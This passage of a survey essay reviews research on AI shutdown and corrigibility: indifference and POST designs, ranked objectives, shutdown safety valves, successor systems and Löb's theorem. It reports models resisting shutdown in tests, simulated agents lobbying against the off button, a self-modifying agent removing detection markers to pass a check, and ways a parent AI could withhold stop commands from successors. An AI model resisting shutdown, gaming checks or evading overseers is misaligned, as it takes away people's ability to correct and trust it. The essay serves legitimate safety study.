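He makes a similar point about a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar on what systems do in unfamiliar situations. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data. In a new situation, each goal that favours shutdown has a counterpart that swaps the reward for shutting down with the reward for some state the system can keep returning to, and is otherwise identical. A sufficiently patient system with the second goal avoids shutdown. If there are many such states, goals that favour shutdown make up a tiny fraction of the total.

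Thorstad thinks the premise about equal likelihood is false. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes will probably not steal an albino snake, even if she has never seen one. Current AI models also learn general features such as theft and danger and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. Experience with some shutdown requests might therefore teach them how to treat others. This is a good reason to reject the theorem as a forecast for such models, though it doesn't show that they have learned to accept shutdown.

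Some current models have resisted shutdown in some tests. Thorstad replies that clearer instructions largely removed this resistance, and that no catastrophe was at stake in the most comprehensive of these tests.

*The Veto Variable* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make accepting correction a stable disposition. A system with that disposition wouldn't need to calculate each time whether to defer. If he is right, training may matter more than the calculations in the off-switch game. The paper also includes the caveat that this depends on whether the disposition carries over to conditions unlike those in training.

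## Objectives designed to make a system accept shutdown

Several researchers have designed objectives that cancel a system's preference about whether someone presses its off switch, outweigh that preference, or make the system prefer shutdown. They all aim for some form of *corrigibility*, which means that a system accepts correction and shutdown, leaves the means of both intact, and passes these traits on to its successors.

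In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed five requirements for a corrigible agent with a shutdown button. As Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, restates them, the agent's objective should give it reason to:

- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- leave people free to press it;
- avoid pressing it itself or getting somebody else to;
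- build helpers and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The difficulty is in meeting all five requirements at once. A machine that does nothing meets the first four, and an ordinary goal-seeking system meets the last.

### Paying the system for what it loses

The oldest design makes the system indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed giving the system extra utility when the button is pressed, equal to the utility it loses because of the press.

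Holtman tested this idea in a simulated car factory. In each of 25 time steps, an AI system can build ten petrol cars, each worth 2 units to it, or ten electric cars, each worth 1 unit. People are gradually turning against petrol cars, and after six steps they press a button that makes every new petrol car worth −2. The system can also build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button later.

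The simulated system always found the best plan available, and without Armstrong's compensating reward it lobbied whenever lobbying had any effect. When one step of lobbying delayed the button press by 1.5 steps or more, people never got to press it during the run.

Designers could try to remove the incentive by hand. In one version of the factory, the system stopped lobbying if electric cars were worth exactly 2 units after the press. At 1.5 it lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. People would have to choose the right number before starting the system, because otherwise it could lobby over the number too. Armstrong's solution was to have the system work out the correct payment itself when the press comes:

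payment = V(normal) − V(after the press)

V(normal) is what the system would have achieved if nobody had pressed the button, and V(after the press) is what it can still achieve. Suppose ten steps remain, in which petrol cars would have earned 200 units and electric cars will earn 100. The payment is the difference, 100 units. The system then gets 200 units with or without the press, so lobbying would only lose it 2 units per step. In Holtman's simulations, the system with this payment did not lobby at any level of lobbying power he tried. Exact indifference therefore holds up well as a system gets better at influencing people.

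The payment also removes any reason to keep the switch working. Suppose the button breaks and fixing it would mean giving up one petrol car. The system expects 200 units with a working button, because the payment makes up for any press, and the same 200 with a broken one, because nobody can interrupt it. Repairing the button would therefore only lose it 2 units.

Holtman found the same problem with other equipment. In one run, the electric-car line would fail at step 10 unless the system gave up one car at step 3 to protect it. A system without the compensating reward protected the line. The indifferent system planned as though nobody would press the button, let the line fail, and could build nothing useful afterwards. In another run, the indifferent system spent the last step before the press upgrading a petrol line that it never used again.

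His remedy is a penalty of 10,000 units in any situation where pressing the button would leave the system unable to reach a minimum level of performance under its new goal. With the penalty, the system paid to protect the electric line. But the penalty protects only what the new goal measures. If a laboratory's definition of a successful shutdown covered only the processors in one building, the system would have no reason to maintain the switch for processors anywhere else.

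A small incentive can also override indifference. Holtman's system would disable the button when doing so happened to raise production by 1%, but left it alone when doing so lowered production by 1%. He therefore recommends making the button take a lot of resources to disable, for example by having the system stop pursuing its normal goal unless it keeps receiving signed messages from people. A more capable system would presumably find ways around such measures that take fewer resources.

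A mistake in the compensation has a similar effect. If the compensation is 5 units too low, the system loses 5 units each time the button is pressed, so it has a reason to prevent the press whenever doing so would lose it less than that. Even if the mistake stays the same size, it becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable, because the system can then prevent the press with a smaller loss.

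The system might also give up its indifference in exchange for something it values. In another of Holtman's simulations, an outsider offered it extra petrol cars if it deleted the payment from its objective. It refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied against the button. When changing its objective carried a penalty of 10,000 units, it took about 5,000 cars to persuade it. Holtman warns that if the penalty is too large, the system might divert resources to protecting its objective from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter it.

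Soares and colleagues studied compensating rewards of this kind in 2015. They proved that the designs they considered failed the fourth requirement, about helpers and successors, and concluded that the problem was wide open. Holtman thinks part of this result came from their mathematical model, which places the agent's objective outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it.

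In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong applied indifference to systems that learn from experience. The warehouse robot in the first section learned to stay out of the transmitter's range because it lost points every time it was stopped. Suppose a short route through that range earns 10 points, but operators stop half the trips, and stopped trips earn nothing. A longer route outside the range earns 8. A robot that averages its results values the short route at 5 and switches to the long one. An *interruptible* learner leaves the stops out of its estimate, values the short route at 10, and keeps using it.

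*The Veto Variable* points out that this guarantee holds only for particular learning algorithms, and only in the limit of unlimited experience. It also concerns what a system learns from past interruptions. A system that can read a description of its off switch and work out that stopping would end its task doesn't need interruptions to learn this, so the method will probably help less with more capable systems.

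### Preferences that ignore how long the system runs

A balance that a 1% gain can upset is a weak safeguard. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes an agent whose lack of preference doesn't depend on a balance. The proposed rule is *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown.

Suppose an agent collects coins. If it will run for one day either way, it prefers five coins to three. But it has no preference between five coins in one day and 50 coins in ten days, even if the 50 is raised to 60. An agent that was indifferent between the original two options would choose the 60 coins, because any small bonus would make it prefer the improved option.

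Thornley proves that POST, together with some other conditions, leads an agent to maximise its expected results while ignoring how likely it is to run for any given length of time. The following example shows why such an agent wouldn't accept worse results to block its off switch.

| Plan | Result if it runs for 1 day | Result if it runs for 10 days | Chance of running for 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
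| Work normally | 4 | 40 | 50% |
| Block the switch, then work | 3 | 39 | 90% |

An ordinary agent expects 22 units from working normally and 35.4 from blocking the switch, so it blocks the switch. Thornley's agent ignores the chances in the last column. It works normally because that is better whether it runs for one day or ten. It would do the same even if it could raise the chance in the last column to 100%, so becoming better at avoiding shutdown gives it no more reason to avoid shutdown.

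The agent will not give up any results to avoid shutdown, but it would block the switch if doing so also made the work more efficient, so that the second row read 5 and 41. Nor would it give up results to repair a broken switch, because a repair that uses one unit makes the result worse at both lengths. A more capable system could probably find more plans that are better at every length and happen to disable the switch.

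The training method is called DReST, for *discounted reward for same-length trajectories*. The trainer puts the agent in the same situation many times and lowers its reward each time it repeats a trajectory length. In a simplified version, the reward for each length starts at 1 and halves with each repetition. An agent that chooses the long trajectory four times earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 1.875, while one that chooses the long and short trajectories twice each earns 3. An agent that can't remember its earlier choices does best by choosing at random with equal chances, which earns about 2.7 on average. The full reward at each length also requires collecting as many coins as possible in that time, so the agent still has reason to work well.

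Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried this on very simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. The agents moved around small grids that contained coins and a button that delayed shutdown. The researchers measured *neutrality* by how evenly an agent spread its choices over the available run lengths. With two lengths, an even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. They measured *usefulness* by the share of available coins the agent collected for the length it chose. The agents learned to do well on both measures.

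*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to agents that run on neural networks. These agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than agents with a more conventional reward, depending on the learning algorithm. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then gave them an unfamiliar test in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened.

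| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

This is the best experimental evidence for any of the designs in this section, because the models carried some of their training over to a new kind of choice. But an agent that fully satisfied Thornley's conditions would never sacrifice anything to influence its shutdown, and the trained models still did so about a quarter of the time. If Llama had a 23% chance of doing so at each of ten independent opportunities, the chance that it would leave its shutdown alone every time would be only 7%. Operators could avoid most of this by always using the model's most likely choice, but the design relies on random choice to keep the agent neutral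 between shorter and longer runs. Both models are also far too weak to do AI research.

### Ranking obedience above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University leaves the system with an ordinary incentive to do its task and tries to outweigh it by giving the system five separate objectives in a fixed order of importance. The weights in the table are an example.

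| Rank | Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 2 |
| 2 | Access to the switch | 0 if the switch is as likely to work as before, negative if that has changed | 1 |
| 3 | Truthfulness | +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise | 0.5 |
| 4 | Low impact | 0 if it keeps other options open, down to −1 if it closes them | 0.3 |
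| 5 | The task | Between −*B* and *B* | 0.1 |

The system maximises the weighted total of the five scores. If α₁ to α₅ are the weights, they must decrease down the table and satisfy three conditions:

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅

α₄ > (2B / |c_min|) α₅

Here c_min is the low-impact score of an irreversible action. In the example, *B* is 1 and c_min is −1, so the conditions become 2 > 0.75, 0.5 > 0.25 and 0.3 > 0.2, and all three hold.

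These conditions ensure that disobedience never raises the system's total score. If the system acts without approval, its weighted score for deference falls from +2 to −2, a loss of 4 units. It could gain at most 1.5 units on truthfulness, low impact and the task combined, which leaves a safety margin of 2.5. The same calculation gives a margin of 0.5 against lying and 0.1 against irreversible actions.

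Nayebi's system therefore waits for approval no matter how certain it is or how it rates the person's judgement. This removes a weakness of the off-switch game, but it also means the system waits when bypassing people would help them, as at the waterworks in the previous section.

The guarantee is exact only if the system has exactly these objectives and plans perfectly. For a system that has learned them approximately, Nayebi proves a limit on the chance that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible in a single step:

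P(failure) ≤ Cε

*C* is the sum of the reciprocals of the margins. In the example, this is 1/2.5 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.1 = 12.4. The total error ε is how far the system's plan falls short of the best plan, plus four times the largest difference between the system's learned objective and the intended one.

A total error of 0.001 therefore allows a failure rate of about 1.2%. The weighted score in the example can vary by 6.5 units, so an error of 0.001 is about one part in 6,500. If the learned objective is off by 0.001, the total error is at least 0.004 and the limit rises to about 5%. Once the total error exceeds about 0.08, the limit is over 100% and no longer constrains the failure rate. The actual failure rate might be far below the limit, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

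Self-improvement makes the error harder to control. The theorem uses the largest error in any situation the system could be in, and a more capable system can reach situations its training never covered. Retraining the objectives during a redesign also introduces new errors. If the total error started at 0.001 and tripled with each generation, the limit would be useless after four generations.

Designers can widen the margins by giving the task less weight. Reducing its weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers *C* to about 5.4. But a planning error of 0.001 could then reduce task performance by 0.1 units, compared with 0.01 before. Multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies the errors by ten too.

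At a failure rate of 1.2% per step, a system that makes 100 independent decisions has about a 71% chance of failing at least once. Nayebi offers a separate theorem for many steps, but it requires the safety margins to be large compared with everything the system might gain later. With the weights in the example, the theorem applies only if the system values each step less than about 1.3% as much as the one before. No choice of weights raises this limit to 10%, but a system that carries out long research projects has to value the future much more than that. Nayebi suggests larger gaps between weights for more patient systems, but larger weights also increase what the system might gain later.

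Obedience also isn't enough to make the system beneficial. Nayebi proves that a system can meet the requirements in a single step and still leave people worse off, so he also assumes that people are vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense.

### Systems that want to shut down

A system whose objective favors being off has no reason to resist its off switch. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter described such an agent in 2016. According to *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), it heads for a state it can't leave, which amounts to shutdown, and does so immediately if possible. This is safe in one sense, but a system that turns itself off as soon as it starts isn't useful.

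*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops a more useful version, close to an earlier proposal by Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson. The system's main goal is to shut down, but the designers make that difficult. Its second goal, if it can't shut down, is to do useful work. The designers could also promise to shut it down in return for good work. A weak system can't reach the switch, so its best option is to work, but one with dangerous abilities can and shuts itself down, much as high pressure opens the safety valve on a boiler.

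Conitzer suggests placing the system inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability gives the system a way out, and a simple shutdown button sits between the two. For example, if the designers worry that the system could gain unrestricted internet access, they could set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as it visits, and tell the system about it. If they worry that it could manipulate people, they could provide puzzles about what people are thinking that are easier to solve than manipulating someone.

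The design resembles the tripwires that Bostrom discussed, except that the system's goal is to set one off, which a system would normally have reason to avoid. It is also the only design in this section meant to work more reliably as capability rises, because a more capable system is better at finding a way to the button, which is what people want it to do under this design.

A system that aims to shut down could do harm in the process. Conitzer's most extreme example is a system that destroys the world to make sure it shuts down. More plausibly, a system might first create other powerful AI systems to check that it stays off, or spend months changing the world so that its shutdown plan can't fail. Designers could tell it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but they would have to define side effects precisely, which is hard for any objective. A system that couldn't reach its shutdown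 button might also frighten people into pressing it, which Soares and colleagues' third requirement was meant to prevent.

The system also has to interact with people to be useful. If it can manipulate them through ordinary conversation but can't solve any of the puzzles, the inner sandbox is too strong, and the system may become dangerous before it can shut down.

A shutdown that works as intended can also cause trouble. Suppose a system runs a country's electricity grid for five years, then solves a puzzle and turns itself off. Conitzer worries that people might depend on it by then. They could go back to an older model, unless the new system solved the puzzle using a widely published discovery that the older model could use too. He therefore prefers puzzles that a system will either solve immediately or never solve.

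Operators could also defeat the design by refusing to treat a shutdown as a warning. When a system shuts itself down, the laboratory loses a valuable product, and the easiest response is to strengthen the inner sandbox and start again. Each time, the next system has to be more capable to reach the button. Competing companies might keep strengthening their sandboxes until a system had a dangerous ability that none of the exits covered.

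Conitzer sets out assumptions under which the design would prevent people from ever building a dangerous system. For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level must be enough to escape the inner sandbox. People must build and fully evaluate a system between the two levels before trying anything stronger. That system must immediately use the button, and people must then stop building stronger ones. He presents these assumptions mainly to show how much could go wrong.

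Self-improvement can make it especially hard to ensure that some system is able to shut itself down but not yet dangerous. Suppose systems can shut themselves down at an ability of 100 and become dangerous at 150. If the current system is at 90 and each generation is 20% more capable, the next one reaches 108 and shuts itself down while still harmless. If each generation is twice as capable, the next one reaches 180. It may still try to shut itself down, but it is already dangerous, and people have had no warning. An automated laboratory might also start a stronger system before anyone has finished evaluating the current one.

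### What these designs cost

Thorstad objects that designs of this kind impose a "safety tax", meaning they make systems safer by making them perform worse. His main example is Thornley's design. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button that extends the run and collect 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100 coins, while a neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both score 100% on usefulness, because each collects every coin available in the time it has. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the longer run.

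Thorstad compares the reasoning of Thornley's agent to a bad argument for not paying taxes: whether or not you go to jail, you would rather have kept your money. The argument leaves out that paying affects whether you go to jail. Thornley's agent likewise ignores that its actions affect how long it runs. If running out of power counts as shutdown, for example, a neutral robot would have no reason to spend time recharging.

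As Thorstad acknowledges, Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. Thornley argues that agents can still be useful if they pursue their goals well for each length of time they might run. This is a good reply where people decide how long the system runs. A laboratory that wants another week of work from a research system can leave it on, so the system doesn't have to keep itself running. The reply is weaker for a robot or a long-running agent that has to look after itself when nobody is watching.

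The other designs also have drawbacks. Holtman's system upgrades equipment it will never use, Nayebi's waits for approval when acting at once would be better, and Conitzer's may waste time looking for the exit. Conitzer expects a good decision-maker to soon stop looking, but notes that a company might leave out the safety valve to avoid even this small loss.

Whether such losses are worth accepting depends on how likely systems are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the case for catastrophic resistance is weak. Suppose a design reduces a system's output from 100 units to 80. If it also removes a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy 10,000 units, it saves 100 units on average, which is much more than the 20 lost. If the chance is 0.1%, it saves only 10 units, which is less than the loss. Nobody has measured that chance for systems much more capable than today's.

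### Getting the chosen objective into the system

All these arguments assume that designers can give a system the objective they have chosen, but current training doesn't do this exactly. Conitzer notes that a language model's instructions only partly determine what it does. If earlier training has taught a model to complete every objective it receives, and its designers then tell it to shut down quickly or else do some useful work, it might do the work before shutting down. A model might also appear to have the right objective in every evaluation but act differently elsewhere.

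Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which models responded very differently to the same instruction. The researchers gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% after the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

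However, the researchers could improve the instruction because they saw it fail and the failure did no harm. They were also changing the models' behavior in one task, which is much easier than giving a model an objective that holds in situations nobody has tested.

The consequences of imperfect training depend on the design. A system meant to be indifferent may end up with a slight preference for staying on, which by Thornley's theorem can be enough to make it tamper with the button. A system with Nayebi's ranked objectives may have an error too large for his limit to be useful. Conitzer's design adds a risk because its inner sandbox is deliberately weak. If training failed to make the system want to shut down, the system could leave that sandbox, ignore the button and start trying to escape the outer sandbox.

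## Whether successor systems keep the off switch

Even if training makes a research system shut down whenever somebody tells it to, that system can still build one that doesn't. This matters if it designs its own replacement, because people will soon depend on the replacement's off switch instead.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) therefore makes obedience in successors a separate requirement, the fourth of the five in the previous section. Its example is an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could program the machines to halt safely when somebody presses the agent's own shutdown button, but writing that code takes time and computing power.

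### Why an indifferent system drops the switch

The compensation described in the previous section makes a system indifferent to whether its off switch is pressed, by making up for what it would lose. Soares and colleagues proved that a system compensated this way will not sacrifice even a little to make its successors obey the switch.

In an example with invented numbers, machines that obey the button do slightly less work, and the designers impose a penalty of 1,000 units if the machines keep running after a shutdown.

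| | Machines obey | Machines don't obey |
|---|---|---|
| Work if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Score for the shutdown itself | 0 | −1,000 |
| Payment after a press | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

The payment cancels the penalty along with everything else, so machines that ignore the button are worth one unit more whether or not anybody presses it. This would be true even if the penalty were a million.

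A system that is indifferent to its off switch would include one in a successor if that took no effort, but it leaves the switch out when doing so saves effort or resources. The better a system is at engineering, the more of these savings it will find. Leaving out the switch can also affect more systems than a broken button would, because a successor without a switch may use its own code as the starting point for whatever it builds next.

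Designers could add a separate penalty for building anything without a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues think this is generally unsatisfactory, because the system would still have a reason to look for a design the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. Designers also can't tell the system to preserve the switch above everything else, since it might then use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. Designers would have to decide how much of its normal work a system should sacrifice for the switch, because the five requirements don't specify how much.

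### When an agent keeps its goal

If designers did find the right objective, a system might pass it on without being told to. Omohundro argued that an agent will normally protect its goal, because a future self that still has the goal is more likely to achieve it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), using a model where an agent can rewrite itself in any way at every step. They found that whether the agent keeps its goal depends on how it evaluates a rewrite.

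One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that replaces its goal of winning with one that is always fully satisfied.

- A *hedonistic* agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. It types the command, since every position will count as perfect afterwards.
- An *ignorant* agent doesn't take into account that a rewrite will change its later moves. It sees no difference between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it may damage itself by accident.
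- A *realistic* agent predicts how the new version would play and judges those games by its present goal. It leaves the command alone, because the new version would have no reason to win.

Everitt and colleagues worry most about the hedonistic agent. After the change, it might care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shut it down. They proved that the realistic agent makes only harmless changes, meaning that every later version serves the original goal as well as the first version would have.

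That helps preserve the off switch only if the original goal includes keeping it. An agent with an ordinary goal will also protect that goal from its designers, and Everitt and colleagues point out that it will resist their attempts to correct a mistake. They also note that an agent meant to learn its goal gradually has a reason to modify itself to stop learning, which would end the uncertainty that makes a system defer in the off-switch game. An indifferent agent would pass on its indifference to its successors, including its unwillingness to give up anything to keep the switch.

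*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that the theorem also depends on assumptions that common designs break. The agent must use a model of the world to judge future situations by its current goal, but many learning systems have no such model. It must also predict how a rewrite would change its behaviour, which Q-learning, a standard training method, doesn't do. Finally, its goal must not give it a reason to change that goal, and designers can't assume this if the system learned the goal from data.

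Jakub Tětek and colleagues dropped the assumption of perfect rationality in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020). To study the worst case, they again let the agent rewrite itself without limit. If the agent has a slightly wrong goal, a slightly wrong model of the world or the wrong degree of patience, the harm doesn't grow over time. But if it sometimes chooses an action slightly worse than the best one, the harm can grow exponentially.

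An agent might count each step into the future 10% less than the one before, and overlook any loss worth less than one unit to it today. It would then accept a rewrite that loses 1.1 units at the next step, 2.8 units ten steps from now, or 100 units 44 steps from now, because each of these losses is worth slightly less than one unit today. A missing stop routine is this kind of fault, since it does no harm until somebody needs to stop the system, which could be many generations later.

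### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A system might try to prove that a successor is safe instead of estimating whether it is. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that this approach runs into a problem in mathematical logic. They were studying *tiling* agents, which build successors that share their goals, much as one tile in a pattern follows another.

Suppose the parent relies on a fixed set of axioms and rules, called *T*, and builds a successor only if it can prove in *T* that the successor will do nothing unsafe. The successor uses *T* as well, and acts only when it has found a proof that the action is safe. It is cleverer than its parent, so the parent can't work out in advance which actions it will take or what proofs it will find. The parent therefore needs a general argument:

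1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step looks obvious, but the parent can't prove it. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if *T* can prove "if *T* proves P, then P is true", *T* can already prove P itself. With □P for "*T* proves P" and ⊢ for "proves":

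if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P

The parent can therefore trust the successor's proof that an action is safe only where *T* already proves the action safe without relying on that trust. The parent would have to examine each action separately, which defeats the purpose of building a cleverer successor. If *T* could prove the second step for every statement, it could also prove every statement, including false ones, so its proofs would be worthless.

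A parent can prove that a suitably weaker set of axioms is reliable, so it could give that set to its successor. But the successor would then have to give its own successor an even weaker set. If the first system had 100 extra axioms, each stating that the axioms below it are reliable, and every generation gave up one, the hundredth successor would have none left.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed the problem and several partial solutions in 2015. One solution uses an endless descending series of axiom systems, each of which can prove that the next is reliable. The construction is artificial and mainly shows that the obstacle isn't absolute. Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed that a system can describe its own probabilities consistently if it allows for a very small error. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues went further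 in 2016 with *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. A system using it learns to trust its own later judgements, but only in the long run, and the method needs far too much computing to be practical.

Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources, so limiting the length of proofs isn't enough to avoid the problem. Abram Demski and others have kept studying when an agent can trust its successors, but the results still concern idealised reasoners rather than trained models.

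The obstacle is less serious for the off switch than it may sound. No current AI system acts only on proofs, and people have good reasons to trust one another without proofs. The obstacle also arises only where safety depends on the successor's reasoning. A parent system can check that a new program contains the stop routine and can't overwrite it, without trusting the program's reasoning. This check would protect the switch only in that program. If the program later builds helpers, it decides whether they have a switch, so the parent would again have to trust its reasoning.

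### Whether lost corrigibility comes back

If nobody can prove that a successor is fully corrigible, some successors will probably fall short. The main dispute is about what happens next.

Christiano argued in a 2017 essay that flaws in a system's corrigibility would tend to shrink. A roughly corrigible system wants people to be able to correct it, so if it notices that it is less corrigible than they would like, it tells them or helps to fix the problem. It also makes any successor as corrigible as it can, because people want that. Christiano pictured a broad basin with full corrigibility at the bottom. Designers wouldn't have to hit the bottom exactly, because a system that started anywhere in the basin would move towards it.

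Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think that systems tend to become less corrigible as they become more capable. A system that is good at getting results finds and overcomes obstacles, and being stopped is an obstacle to almost any result. They see corrigibility as an exception that training attaches to this general skill, and as the skill improves, the system gets better at reasoning its way around the exception. Soares added in 2022 that ability will probably carry over to new situations better than corrigibility does. False beliefs and bad methods make a system fail at its tasks in any situation, which gives it reason to correct them, but losing corrigibility doesn't cause comparable failures.

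Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on repair. If each generation has a 1% chance of losing corrigibility and nothing ever restores it, the chance that it survives 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now let the loss be five times as likely, but give each generation that lacks the property a chance of getting it back. If *p* is the chance that the current generation is corrigible and *r* is the chance of repair, the next generation's chance is:

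0.95p + r(1 − p)

This settles at r / (r + 0.05).

| Chance of repair per generation | Chance that the hundredth successor is corrigible |
|---|---|
| 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0% | 0.6% |

A process with a 50% chance of repair does far better than the one with no repair, even though it loses corrigibility five times as often. Christiano and his critics disagree mainly about which row of this table is realistic.

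Even the top row isn't very safe, because there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 successors will lack corrigibility, and each such gap lasts two generations on average. If a single uncorrigible generation can do irreversible harm or prevent the repair, the 91% figure isn't very reassuring. The table also uses a fixed chance of repair, but that chance could fall as the systems improve, since people can probably retrain a weak system that resists correction but may be unable to retrain a strong one.

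The table treats corrigibility as all or nothing, whereas Christiano is mainly concerned with systems that are mostly corrigible. Suppose instead that each redesign multiplies the existing flaws by some factor and adds a new flaw of 0.1%. If each system repairs half of the flaws it inherits, the factor is 0.5 and the total never rises above 0.2%. If the factor is 1.5, the total is only 1.3% after five generations, but 11% after ten and 87% after 15. A laboratory might not be able to tell these two cases apart in the first few generations.

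Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to answer Yudkowsky and Soares in 2024 by proposing that designers make corrigibility a system's only goal. If a system also has the goal of curing diseases, it has a reason to trade away some corrigibility for more cures. A system whose only goal is to keep people able to correct it has no such reason, and would do medical research because they asked it to. Building a successor without an off switch would conflict with that goal, so the fourth requirement would follow from it.

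Harms has since come to regard his mathematical definition of corrigibility as seriously flawed, and has warned against relying on the basin picture. The warning also applies to Christiano. A system can repair only what it recognises as a flaw, so if its idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong, it may carefully build successors that are corrigible in the wrong sense.

### Whether an AI would hold back from building successors

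An AI system that cares about its own goal has the same problem controlling its successors as people have controlling it. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2017) used this to argue that a dangerous system might restrain itself.

Gans, an economist, considers an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which might seize all the world's resources to do so. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that to gain power it must switch on one that specialises in gaining power. A creator has a control problem if the new AI has different interests, is more powerful than its creator, and wants more resources than the creator and everyone no stronger than the creator hold in total. An AI that specialises in gaining power meets all three conditions. It would take everyone's resources, including the paperclip AI's, and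 no more paperclips would be made. A paperclip AI that understood this would never switch it on, but it would still build research AIs because it could withhold resources from them.

The obstacle from Löb's theorem gives this argument some support, because the paperclip maker couldn't prove that a cleverer successor would stay loyal. But Gans assumes that it would certainly lose everything by building one, and a smaller risk might not stop it. Suppose it could make 100 paperclips alone, 1,000 with a loyal successor and none with a disloyal one. On average, it would gain by building the successor whenever the chance of loyalty was above 10%. It also might not have a choice, since a laboratory could order it to design the next system.

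Gans considers two ways the restraint could fail. First, the AI might be better than people at giving its successor a goal that keeps it loyal. Gans doubts this, because an AI built to gather power could never be sure it had enough, and so would have a reason to continue. Second, the AI might improve itself directly, without creating a separate agent, and bind its later self to its original goal. Gans says he can't settle whether this is possible. If it is, the danger he set out to dismiss remains. The realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues would want to improve itself in this way.

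An AI could also solve the control problem for itself alone, by building successors with a working off switch that only it controls. Tests might not reveal this. If people sent their stop commands through the parent AI, and the parent passed them on, the successor would stop every time until the parent disagreed with a command and withheld it. To find out whether they could stop the successor themselves, people would need to send commands by a route that the parent didn't control.

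The restraint Gans describes could end just when AI systems become good at alignment research, because the methods that let people control a stronger system might let an AI control one too. The AI would then have little reason to avoid building one.

### Experiments on self-modifying systems

Researchers have begun to test whether rules and habits survive when AI systems rewrite themselves. In most of these experiments, the underlying model stays the same and the system changes only its scaffold, including its instructions. None of the experiments described here tested an off switch, but they are relevant because an off switch could disappear through what *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls *safety-property erosion*. In this process, successive updates weaken a once-reliable constraint, even as the system gets better at its tasks.

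The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own code. After it attempts a set of programming tasks, a model reviews the record and proposes a change. The agent makes the change, and the new version attempts the tasks. The system uses test scores to evaluate changes, whereas Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine requires proof that a change is useful. Versions with higher scores are more likely to become the starting point for further changes. On a standard set of software problems, the agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50%.

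In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a different fault in its agents, which sometimes claimed to have used a tool when they hadn't. A program looked for such claims using markers in the agents' output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The agents still made false claims, but the program could no longer detect them. A laboratory that checked its off switch by looking for the line "shutdown complete" in a log could be misled in the same way.

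#### A habit that outlasts its cause

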